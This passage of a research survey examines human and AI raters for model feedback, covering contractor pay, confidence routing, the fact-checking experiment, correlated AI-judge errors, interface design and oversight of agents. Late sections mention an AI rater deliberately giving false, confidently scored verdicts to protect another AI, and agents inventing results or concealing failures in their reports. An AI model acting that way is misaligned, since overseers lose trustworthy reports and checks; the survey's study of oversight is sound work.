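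Mercor, one of the largest firms supplying this work, began in 2023 as a recruitment platform. By August 2026 it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026). *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports advertised hourly rates of $400 for attorneys, $170 for physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, where many of the academic studies recruit their raters.

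The advertised rates are misleading about typical earnings. Mercor pays an average of about $133 per contractor per day, which equals 20 minutes of an attorney's work at $400 an hour. Most contractors must therefore earn much less than $400 an hour or work very few hours. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) also describes the work as precarious, even for highly qualified people.

One worker in a 凤凰网 article, called Katya, had lost work in content marketing to AI. Like most of the workers in the article, she used a false name for fear of retaliation. An AI system interviewed her for Mercor, and she had to agree to monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people writing questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and long lists of criteria. Each task took hours. She liked the work and the pay, but managers called the company behind the project only "the client"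 and did not say what the data was for.

The project stopped two days after Katya started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. Mercor's next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed. The job was to rate chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. She was afraid that this work would disappear too, so she kept rating until she was too tired to go on.

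## Dividing judgements between people and AI raters

An AI rater can check all forty sentences of the warfarin answer in a few minutes, for a small fraction of a pharmacist's fee, and will probably be right about most of them. A company that knew which of the AI's verdicts to distrust could pay the pharmacist to check only those.

Routing by confidence is one way to divide judgements between people and AI raters. The AI rater gives a verdict on every item, with a confidence score. The company keeps the verdicts that score above some threshold and sends the other items to people. With AI assistance, a person judges the item after seeing something an AI system has produced, such as search results or a suggested verdict. A company can also combine the two by giving AI assistance to the people who judge the routed items.

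Computer scientists studied this kind of hand-over well before chatbots. In selective prediction, a model declines to answer when it is unsure. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel described in 2018, also takes account of how well the person is likely to do. If the AI has a 60% chance of being right about an item, it should hand the item to someone with an 80% chance but not to someone who is guessing, whereas a fixed confidence threshold would give the same decision for both.

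### When routing improves accuracy

The gain over using the AI alone is

(share of items sent to people) × (people's accuracy on those items − the AI's accuracy on them)

For this to be positive, the AI's errors usually have to be concentrated among the items it is unsure about. People also have to make different errors from the AI, because they cannot correct it on items they also get wrong.

Suppose an AI rater judges 100 sentences and gets 88 right, and a company has people rejudge the 15 it is unsure about. If the AI's confidence is informative, it might get only 9 of those 15 right, so people who get 11 right raise the total to 90. If people struggle with the same sentences and also get only 9 right, the total stays at 88 and the company has paid them without improving accuracy. If the AI's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, it will get 13 of the 15 right, and people who get 11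 right will lower the total to 86.

An AI rater's confidence can be almost useless for predicting whether its answer is correct. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer. On a task about empathy, Jev was at least 90% confident about 78% of the items. It classified 38.3% of those items correctly, compared with 37.1% of all items in the task.

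### The fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind

Jain and colleagues tested both routing and assistance on their 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies. Their AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that they had trained on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, and a program discarded the runs with formatting errors, leaving about 33. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of runs that gave that verdict became the AI's confidence.

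The AI alone was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of unaided people about 80.6%. (An appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for the majority vote without explaining the difference.) But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. They were right 71.3% of the time, and the AI 60.5%. Giving people those 280 sentences and keeping the AI's verdicts on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

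The combined figure is easy to reproduce:

- The AI was right about 0.877 × 1,918 = 1,682 sentences in total, including 0.605 × 280 = 169 of the uncertain ones.
- It was therefore right about 1,682 − 169 = 1,513 of the 1,638 sentences it kept, or 92%.
- People were right about 0.713 × 280 = 200 of the sentences they received.
- Together, they were right about (1,513 + 200) / 1,918 = 89.3%.

Routing thus corrected a net 31 sentences, and people judged only 15% of the total. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the result is slightly optimistic. But a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the choice was not critical.

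### What to show the person

The next question was whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. This is a hard test of assistance, because the AI is less accurate than the people it is helping.

Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided. Eight saw different parts of the AI's output: search results, quotations selected from them, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, in various combinations. The last group saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate. These are the accuracies of individual raters in three of the groups:

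| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row, since the AI was right about 60.5% of these sentences.)

Showing raters the AI's reasoning along with its verdict improved their accuracy the most when the AI was right and reduced it the most when the AI was wrong. These raters were over-relying on the AI, since without help they would have judged more sentences correctly in the cases where it was wrong. Raters who saw a verdict with a confidence score also over-relied on it. A verdict shown by itself did not cause a statistically significant drop in accuracy, so over-reliance seems to arise when something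 else on the screen makes the verdict more convincing.

Showing raters search results together with selected quotations was the only assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy. It saves raters from having to find sources but lets them draw their own conclusions. The evidence can also be sound even when the AI's conclusion is wrong. An AI rater might find a drug leaflet that warns against taking ibuprofen with warfarin, misread it, and call the ibuprofen sentence accurate. A rater who sees only the quotation may read it correctly, while one who also sees the AI's explanation may not read the quotation carefully. Search results without the selected quotations made little difference (68.7%), perhaps because there was too much to read.

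Debate did not cause over-reliance, but it did not improve accuracy either. Raters in that group were right 64.9% of the time, slightly but not significantly less often than unaided raters. They had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it. The model also had not been trained to argue for both sides, so this result is weak evidence about debate with better debaters.

Warnings and a bonus did not prevent over-reliance on the AI. Every assisted group read a warning that the AI's output could be misleading. In a further test, the researchers offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

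The researchers then collected more ratings with search results and quotations so they could take majority votes. The majority vote was correct for 84.5% of the 280 sentences, or 237. Adding these to the AI's 1,513 correct judgements gives an overall accuracy of 91.2%, which matches the paper's 91.3%, allowing for rounding.

### The benefit disappears with practice

People from the earlier experiments could join that last one, so practice may explain some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%. Later experiments make this more plausible. Jain and colleagues recruited from the same pool after its members had done more fact-checking, and unaided individuals judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%.

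Routing still worked, reaching 90.3% with unaided people. Showing raters search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference (90.5%). Showing them everything, including verdicts and confidence, had been roughly neutral for beginners but now reduced accuracy. Raters with this full assistance judged 70.0% of the 280 uncertain sentences correctly, compared with 74.1% for unaided raters.

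The best evidence that quotations help beginners is therefore the comparison of separate groups, 73.3% against 67.3%. Its *p*-value was 0.023, but it was one of nine comparisons with unaided raters. Even if no form of assistance had any effect, the chance of at least one result this strong could be about one in five. The evidence for routing is firmer because routing improved accuracy in both the first and the last round.

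### Harder tasks

Two follow-up studies, which share a lead researcher with the original, tried the same ideas beyond fact-checking. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions about science, long documents and deception, among other subjects. On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Routing by confidence reached 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.

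Neither condition for a gain was well met here. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues also tried splitting questions into parts and giving people the parts the AI was unsure about. This helped with some factual questions but not with deception. Given a conversation in which an AI system giving gardening advice might be behaving suspiciously, the model produced only subtasks about gardening, so nobody was asked to decide whether the system was behaving suspiciously.

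In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. People and AI were more evenly matched on these. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items, so a perfect router that picked the right answer whenever either had it would be right 78.0% of the time (65.3 + 12.7).

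Real routers fell far short of this. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and other settings, the best routing rule for each was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two sources, even though the researchers picked the best rule after seeing the test results. The 78.0% is also an unrealistic target, because someone guessing between two options will be right on about half of the items the AI gets wrong, and there is no way to predict which guesses those will be. The researchers also deliberately chose tasks on which AI models did poorly, which leaves more errors for people to correct.

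Assisted groups made errors more like the AI's. On items that Sonnet got wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time. Groups that saw Sonnet's three most likely answers, in random order and with a short reason for each, were right 20.6% of the time. This drop is not visible in overall accuracy, which hardly changed because the assisted groups did better where Sonnet was right. Shi and colleagues caution that comparing these groups does not prove the assistance caused the drop, but the fact-checking experiment showed the same pattern.

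### Panels of AI raters

A second opinion from another AI rater would cost much less than one from a person, but AI raters tend to make the same mistakes. If they made different mistakes, a company could take their majority vote and call in people only when the raters disagreed.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Models with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than its best member.

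All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, but they were wrong on 29 of those (9.1%). If their errors had been independent, the error rate on these items would have been about 0.02%. A company that asked people to judge only the items the models disagreed on would have missed all 29 errors.

Adding more AI raters helps little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth only about two independent votes. Replacing one or two strong but redundant models with weaker, less similar ones improved accuracy by at most 1.1 points. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models beat the best single one by 0.06 points. Asking one model repeatedly is even less useful. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by the same Qwen model,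 which makes five votes worth barely more than one.

Better models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models. Models with different designs can also share errors. Jev writes no reasoning, so Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had reason to expect different errors from it than from language models that reason before answering. But when they collected Jev's most confident errors on seven sets of texts scored against rubrics, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Human raters had disagreed about most of these items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

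Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model is still a good way to save money. On most of the datasets, it matched the best language model for less than half the cost. But it never beat the best single AI rater by more than 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

People seem to give a more independent second opinion than another model does. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's, compared with 0.60 between Claude Sonnet's and Gemini's. *Nine Judges* estimates that ten human labels were worth four to six independent votes. That estimate is somewhat generous to people, because the "correct" answer was the majority verdict of 100 people, so a misreading that most of them shared would not count as an error.

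### What it costs to audit with an AI judge

With routing, nobody checks the verdicts the AI is confident in. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI made about 236 errors, and 125 of them were on sentences it did not pass to people. If an AI rater is wrongly confident that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, the pharmacist never sees the sentence. To find out how common such errors are, a company needs people to check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

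An AI judge might make this audit cheaper. It judges a large number of answers, and people label a smaller sample to measure how often it is wrong, so that the company can correct for its errors. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, worked out when this costs less than having people label everything in the audit. Let θ be the true share of correct answers, *s* the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and α the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The judge accepts a share *q* of all answers:

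*q* = *s*θ + α(1 − θ), and therefore θ = (*q* − α) / (*s* − α)

If one AI verdict costs *c* times as much as one human label, the AI judge is cheaper when

(√*A* + √(*cD*))² < θ(1 − θ)

where

- *A* = [θ√(*s*(1 − *s*)) + (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α))]² / (*s* − α)² is the uncertainty from measuring the judge's errors on a human-labelled sample
- *D* = *q*(1 − *q*) / (*s* − α)² is the uncertainty from the AI's verdicts

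Suppose 80% of a model's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Suppose also that an AI verdict costs 1% as much as a human label. Then *q* = 0.78, *A* = 0.076 and *D* = 0.238. The left side is 0.105, which is less than the 0.16 on the right, so the AI judge is cheaper. To estimate the 80% with a standard error of two percentage points, direct auditing needs 0.16 / 0.02² = 400 human labels. The cheapest design with the AI judge needs about 224 human labels and 3,950 AI verdicts, which together cost as much as 263 human labels.

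If the judge instead accepts 40% of the wrong answers, it still gives the right verdict 88% of the time, but *A* rises to 0.245. This is above 0.16, so the judge would not be worth using even if it were free. Measuring its errors precisely enough would take 613 human labels, more than auditing the answers directly would take.

In tests with real models, most AI judges did not reduce the number of human labels needed. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge each other's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairs of judge and answering model. With AI verdicts counted as free, the judge saved human labels in 6 pairs on a text benchmark and in none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would have required four times as many human labels as direct auditing.

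The calculation also overstates the saving from using the AI judge, because it assumes that the company can choose how many correct and wrong answers people label. In the example above, people need to label 57 wrong answers. If one answer in five is wrong, they would have to check about 286 answers to find that many, which cuts the saving from about a third to less than a fifth.

The audited model's own confidence can reduce the number of labels a direct audit needs, even if that confidence is badly calibrated. The company groups answers by confidence and samples from each group in proportion to its size. In simulations with 200 labels, this method estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy with a typical error of 2.5 points. Sampling the same number of answers from every group gave an error of 4.6 points, because it uses too many labels on the few low-confidence answers.

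### Will people keep adding accuracy?

Routing works only while people beat the AI on some items, and AI raters are improving much faster than people. The AI in the fact-checking experiment is several generations old. Xu and colleagues found that on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least certain, which a router would send to people, unaided people were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%. Those people were not experts, who might have done better but would have cost more.

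Jain and colleagues reply first that AI abilities are uneven. An AI rater that is better overall can still be worse than people on some kinds of item, and a person and an AI together may be harder for a policy in training to fool than either alone. This is plausible, but someone has to identify the items on which the AI is worse. Using confidence to identify them worked for fact-checking but mostly failed elsewhere.

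Their second reply is that people are the authority on what people want. However good an AI rater becomes at predicting preferences, it could not be sure of them in a completely new situation without asking people. This is a strong argument for having people judge questions of value, but it does not apply to questions of fact, such as whether ibuprofen is safe.

Experts could also write a rubric for the AI to apply, instead of reviewing its verdicts. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) proposes this, warning that people who review AI verdicts under time pressure tend to rubber-stamp them. The rubric lists the information an answer should contain, and the expert writes it before the AI judges the answer, so the AI's verdict cannot sway them. But the AI will check only what the expert thought of, so if the pharmacist's list does not mention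 painkillers, the AI will not flag the ibuprofen sentence.

The last reply is that a capable AI rater might deliberately give false verdicts, for example to protect another AI system. People would then be worth having as a check even if they were less accurate on average. Routing by confidence would not protect against this, because such a rater could report high confidence in its false verdicts. Instead, people would have to choose at random which verdicts to check.

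## Designing the screen on which people give feedback

In the fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind, what the screen showed beginners affected their accuracy. Yet Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, complains that alignment researchers often treat the interface as an implementation detail.

### Five stages between an output and a judgement

Shi divides a feedback interface into five stages, adapting a model that researchers use to describe charts and other visualizations. The warfarin error could go unnoticed at any of these stages.

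| Stage | What happens | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The system selects outputs to show | Both answers call ibuprofen safe, so the rater's choice reveals nothing about that sentence |
| Transformation | Software turns the outputs into something easier to judge, such as a summary | The summary leaves out the ibuprofen sentence |
| Display | The result appears on an interactive page | The page shows the sentence in pale grey |
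| Exploration | The rater compares outputs and looks into details | The rater never opens the part about painkillers |
| Recording | The system turns the rater's response into training data | The rater notices the error but can only click "B is better" |

Sampling also affects how subtle the judgements can be. *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025) automatically filtered out many obviously bad screen designs so that professional designers could comment on subtler problems in plausible ones. A similar filter for warfarin answers would leave raters more time for fluent answers that contain a dangerous sentence. But a reward model trained without any comparisons involving terrible answers might score such an answer too highly.

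Transformation is most useful when the raw output is hard to judge. Shi's example is code, where a rater comparing two programs has to read and run both. A language model could summarize them or point out likely problems, but the rater might then miss whatever the model missed.

Scores shown on the screen can also sway people. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robot movements, with each clip's true score displayed above it as a tiebreaker. In ambiguous pairs, most of them still preferred the lower-scoring clip, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. They were evidently not just copying the scores, but no group made the comparisons without scores, so we can't tell how much the scores influenced them.

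Recording the feedback may lose the most information. Shi compares six interfaces, including the ranking screen that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, and all six ultimately pass pairwise preferences to the training algorithm. A rater might spend five minutes working out that sentence 27 is dangerous, but the algorithm would receive only a preference for the other answer.

### Comparing groups of robot movements

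Using ordinary pairwise comparisons, researchers needed more than 700 judgements to teach a simulated robot something as simple as walking forward. The raters had no say in which pairs they saw. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let raters compare whole groups of clips and choose the groups themselves:

1. Software measures how similar the robot's movements are, allowing for differences in timing, and merges similar ones into larger and larger groups.
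2. A circular chart shows the result. Each segment of the inner ring is one movement, and the segments further out are groups.
3. The rater clicks on two groups, and their clips play side by side. The rater can remove or move clips that don't belong, then picks the group that is closer to the desired behaviour.
4. The software converts this choice into pairs for the reward model.

If one group has five clips and the other has eight, there are 40 possible pairs. The software samples only eight of them, so that every clip appears in at least one pair. When the researchers used all possible pairs, the robot often got stuck with mediocre behaviour.

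Coloured lines across the chart show which clips the rater has already compared. Grey lines suggest new comparisons on which three reward models disagree. To find promising groups, the software calculates

disagreement between the groups / (size ratio × disagreement within the groups)

If the disagreement is 0.6 between two groups and 0.1 within them, the groups score 6 if they are the same size and 3 if one has four clips and the other has eight. The chart does not show the predicted rewards, to avoid influencing the rater.

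Raters can ignore the suggestions, which helps them cover the full range from bad behaviour to good. For example, if they only say that standing is better than lying on the ground, the robot learns to stand still, so they also need to say that crawling forward is better than lying still.

The researchers first tested the method on six control tasks with a simulated rater. They report an improvement of 69.34% over pairwise comparison, but this is probably a difference on a rescaled reward scale rather than a percentage increase in reward. They had rescaled the rewards so that the middle half of the results covered one unit, and the 69.34 is the sum of 41.3 for using groups and 28.04 for choosing them freely, as it would be if these were distances on that scale. The simulated rater also chose groups by their true rewards, on the assumption that a person exploring the chart could perceive these.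 It supplied more preferences too, an average of 690 compared with 400. With equal numbers of preferences, the advantage over pairwise comparison was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.078).

Ten people who used reinforcement learning in their daily work then tried both screens, in varying order. Their task was to teach Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to move to the right. After half an hour of practice, they gave feedback on each screen in seven three-minute rounds, and the system retrained its models after each round.

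Participants supplied 86.7% more preferences in the same time with the groupwise screen than with the pairwise screen. Judged by the true reward, 10.8% of the groupwise preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8% of the pairwise ones. The groupwise screen therefore produced about 167 correct preferences for every 87 from the pairwise screen. The benefit is smaller than this ratio, because one decision about two groups of eight clips creates eight preferences, and a wrong decision can make most of them wrong.

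The robots trained with groups earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648. *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, an announcement from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, reports this 60% improvement in its opening line. But the study was too small to establish that the groupwise screen produces better robots. Seven of the ten participants got a better robot with it, and a result at least that favourable would occur 17% of the time if the screens were equally good.

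Participants rated the groupwise screen as more efficient and useful but harder to use. Even the participant who trained the best robot with it called it "more cognitively demanding".

The method suits robots because people can quickly take in a group of short clips, but reading eight answers of forty sentences each would take perhaps 20 minutes. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend fewer than 200 behaviours per round and doubt that their chart would scale to language models.

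### Splitting two answers into linked claims

For text, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, tried making each comparison easier instead. Their interface, also called DxHF, processes two answers as follows:

- GPT-4o splits each sentence into short claims, keeping to the original wording as far as possible.
- A second model scores each claim's relevance to the conversation from 0 to 1, and the page shows less relevant claims in lighter grey.
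- Lines join similar claims in the two answers, and a keyword on each line describes what they have in common.

When the rater hovers over a claim, the page highlights its counterpart and the original sentence. The rater can also sort the claims by relevance, or close them and read the two answers in full.

If answer A calls ibuprofen safe with warfarin and answer B warns against it, DxHF would probably join the two claims with a line labelled "ibuprofen". Even a rater who knows no pharmacology would see the contradiction and could look it up. If both answers call it safe, however, the line would join two matching claims, which might make the error look confirmed. The relevance model might also treat painkillers as a side issue in a question about living with warfarin and turn the most important claim grey.

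Shi and colleagues first simulated raters by having GPT-4o score the helpfulness of whole answers or separate claims. Splitting answers into claims helped most when the raters were inconsistent, but this may be an artefact of the scoring. According to the paper's formulas, an answer's score is the sum of its claims' scores, so splitting can turn a gap of 0.1 between two answers into a gap of 1. With β = 1, the larger gap alone would raise the simulated rater's accuracy from 52% to 73%.

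The study with real people is better evidence. In it, 160 native English speakers recruited on Prolific each judged five pairs of answers with DxHF and five on an ordinary side-by-side screen. For each pair, they chose the more helpful answer and rated their certainty from 1 to 5. The pairs came from short conversations in Anthropic's preference data, and none required specialist knowledge.

Participants were right 61.6% of the time on the ordinary screen and 66.3% with DxHF (*p* = 0.029), a gain of about 5 percentage points. Excluding participants who gave the highest certainty rating raised the gain to 6.4 points (*p* = 0.006). DxHF added an average of 18 seconds to each judgement. Some participants found it distracting for simple comparisons, and one warned that a reader could analyse the claims without getting an overall impression of the text.

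"Right" here means agreeing with the preference in Anthropic's data. Anthropic's raters reached only about 63% agreement, so some of the errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. The study used just ten pairs of answers. The statistical test suggests that DxHF would help other people with those ten pairs, but it is weak evidence of how much DxHF would help with other pairs.

A follow-up study with 36 people tested the interface with one feature removed at a time. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and 63% without the grey shading. Each figure comes from 108 judgements, so people made one more correct judgement with the full interface than without the links, and four more than without the shading.

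### When the slower screen is worth the time

A company could use those 18 seconds to collect more judgements on the ordinary screen. If an ordinary judgement takes *t* seconds, raters can make (*t* + 18)/*t* of them in the time one DxHF judgement takes.

A rater who is right 50% of the time contributes nothing to a majority vote, so what counts is the margin above 50%. This is 11.6 points on the ordinary screen and 16.3 points with DxHF. The number of votes needed for a reliable majority is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the square of the margin. One DxHF judgement is therefore worth about

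(16.3 / 11.6)² = 1.97

ordinary judgements. DxHF is the better use of time when (*t* + 18)/*t* is less than 1.97, which means when *t* is more than about 18.5 seconds.

Exact calculations for small numbers of raters give a similar picture, assuming that raters make errors independently and are equally accurate on every item:

| Time per ordinary judgement | Judgements in the same total time | Majority on ordinary screen | Majority with DxHF |
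|---|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 3 ordinary or 1 DxHF | 67.1% | 66.3% |
| 27 seconds | 5 ordinary or 3 DxHF | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| 45 seconds | 7 ordinary or 5 DxHF | 74.1% | 78.5% |

Participants in the study probably took longer than 18.5 seconds. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 10 seconds per response, and every answer had at least five sentences. At 15 words a sentence and 240 words a minute, reading two five-sentence answers takes about 38 seconds. An extra 18 seconds would be a small part of the total time for a forty-sentence warfarin answer, but DxHF would probably add more than that because there would be more claims to compare.

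The result depends on how much DxHF improves accuracy. If the true gain is only two points, the break-even time rises to 48 seconds, and a company would do better with the ordinary screen for short answers.

If raters share an error, extra votes do not correct it, so a screen that prompts some of them to check the ibuprofen claim would be worth much more than this calculation suggests. But DxHF also shows every rater the same claims in grey, which could create shared errors and make it worth less. Shi and colleagues found that responses varied less with DxHF, which would happen whether it corrected shared errors or created them.

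### Screens that accept several kinds of feedback

On a more flexible screen, a rater could correct the ibuprofen sentence directly. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) provides such a screen for giving feedback to agents in games and simulations. Users can rate an attempt with a slider, drag several attempts into order, replace a bad action with a better one, demonstrate the task themselves, or brush over the important parts of an image. Experimenters can turn each option on or off and choose whether users see random attempts, increasingly skilled ones, or those on which the reward model is doing badly.

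The software stores all this feedback in one format, which records what the feedback refers to, what kind it is, and details such as who gave it and when. For the warfarin answer, the record could show that a particular rater corrected sentence 27, and a reward model could learn from the old and new versions of that sentence. The researchers had not yet run a large user study. A later framework, *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), classifies feedback along nine dimensions.

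In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), Metz and colleagues tested whether using a variety of feedback helps. They trained reward models on six kinds of feedback, then used those models to train agents on ten simulated tasks. Other kinds of feedback often matched or beat comparisons, and descriptions of good and bad situations generally worked best. Combining all six by averaging the reward models' predictions matched the best single kind on one task but did no better than average on another.

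However, no people took part in the experiment. The software generated the feedback from the true rewards, and each description was the average true reward for a cluster of similar situations. People could not easily supply 10,000 such descriptions. The experiment shows that algorithms can use several kinds of feedback, but it did not test which kinds people are good at giving.

A feedback interface can also record what people do while they use an output. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*, had 24 people carry out tasks on websites that two AI models had built. A browser extension recorded their screens, and the participants then reviewed the recordings and wrote 341 comments on problems. Given the 355 usable recordings, Gemini 3.8 listed 585 problems, including moments when users seemed confused.

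A coding agent revised the websites to fix these problems. The researchers then edited the original model's record of building each site so that the same steps led to the revised version, and fine-tuned the model on the edited records. They did this separately for problems from each of four sources: the recordings, the written comments, an AI agent that used the sites, and another that only read the code. In a comparison, human judges gave the highest ratings to the models trained on problems from the recordings.

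This may not mean that watching people is better than asking them, because Gemini listed more problems than the users did, and its descriptions may have been easier for the coding agent to follow. The method would also work poorly for the warfarin answer, because a patient who believes the ibuprofen sentence will not look confused.

### A new screen that lowered agreement

An attempt to improve a screen can fail even when the people who use it help to design it. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, interviewed six trained annotators at Google about the screen on which they had judged summaries for at least six months. They then built a new screen with more readable text and a highlighting tool. Selecting a word marked it everywhere in the article and the summaries, which made it easier to check what a summary had kept.

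The annotators judged summaries of 500 documents on each screen, with three people per document. Their average agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa that is 0 at chance level and 1 when people always agree, fell from 0.59 on the old screen to 0.46 on the new one. But the task also changed, from picking the best of five summaries to ranking as many of the best as they wanted. The annotators were also new to the second screen, and their agreement recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations. We can't tell how much of the drop the new design caused. Lower agreement also might not have meant worse judgements, because there were no correct answers.

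All six annotators said the highlighting was useful, but one never used it, while another highlighted 509 words. Gooding and colleagues suggest that employees may have felt they had to praise the new tool. This is a reason for caution about favourable comments in other interface studies, where participants usually know which screen the researchers built.

The new screen also recorded how often annotators changed their top choice, which was related to how much they agreed with one another. A company could use these changes to identify difficult items without asking annotators how confident they are.

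### Is the interface an implementation detail?

The evidence on the quality of judgements is against this view. If the result for DxHF holds up, changing the screen improves accuracy about as much as asking three people instead of one (to 66.3% and 67.1% respectively), and takes one person only 18 extra seconds. Companies that publish preference data should at least describe the screen they used, since a different one might have produced different labels.

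There is much less evidence that better screens lead to better models. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Gooding and colleagues trained models on the judgements they collected. Kompatscher and colleagues did, but with only ten participants, and on a robot whose task is far simpler than giving medical advice. Li and colleagues trained language models, but compared sources of criticism rather than rating screen designs.

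The studies were also short. Participants spent 21 minutes giving feedback on each of Kompatscher and colleagues' screens, and about 30 minutes on the whole DxHF study. Professional raters may use the same screen for months, and practice could change how much it helps them. Practice may have made an unfamiliar screen more useful to the Google annotators, but it seems to have removed the benefit of quotations in the fact-checking experiment.

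In a more convincing test, two groups of raters would use different screens for the same number of paid hours, after several weeks of practice. Researchers would then train a copy of the same model on each group's judgements and have experts compare the two models' answers. For questions about warfarin, pharmacists could count how often each model still recommended ibuprofen.

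## Overseeing agents while they act

Suppose the assistant that answered the warfarin question can also order medicines and tries to order ibuprofen for the patient. If a person approves the order, the drug goes to the patient, whereas a rater who misses the false sentence in a written answer adds one bad label to thousands, and developers may still notice the problem before release. A person overseeing the assistant live also has less time to think, and is usually a user who is busy with something else.

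### Approving, interrupting and auditing

A person can approve an action before the agent takes it, interrupt the agent while it works, or audit what it did afterwards.

| Form | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A single harmful action, such as the ibuprofen order | Harm from several actions that each look fine, and anything the agent does without asking |
| Interruption | A task going wrong, such as an agent that starts cancelling other prescriptions | Actions that finish before anyone reacts |
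| Audit | Patterns, such as ibuprofen orders for twelve warfarin patients | Nothing in principle, but the harm may already have happened |

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a person *in* the loop, whom the process needs to produce anything, from a person *on* the loop, who can correct a process that otherwise runs by itself. On this view, someone who approves every request out of habit is part of the process but provides no oversight. People can also set limits in advance, such as forbidding the agent to order anything a doctor hasn't prescribed. Such limits need no attention later, but they cover only the dangers people thought of.

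Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They argue for at least three layers: people who correct single outputs in real time, developers who look for problems across many outputs, and compliance officers who enforce rules and contracts.

### The case for a human in the loop

The argument for having a person approve an agent's actions has four premises:

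1. The person sees the facts that make an action safe or harmful.
2. The person pays attention to each request.
3. The person has the skill to judge it.
4. The person can stop the action in time.

In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that current agents undermine these conditions and that overseeing these agents makes people worse at oversight.

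People often struggle to see the facts because an agent's plans, commands and results appear faster than anyone can read them, so they take shortcuts. The paper cites interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. But agents sometimes invent results or conceal failures in their reports. Also, if a request only says "order pain relief", the person approving it cannot tell that the agent has chosen ibuprofen.

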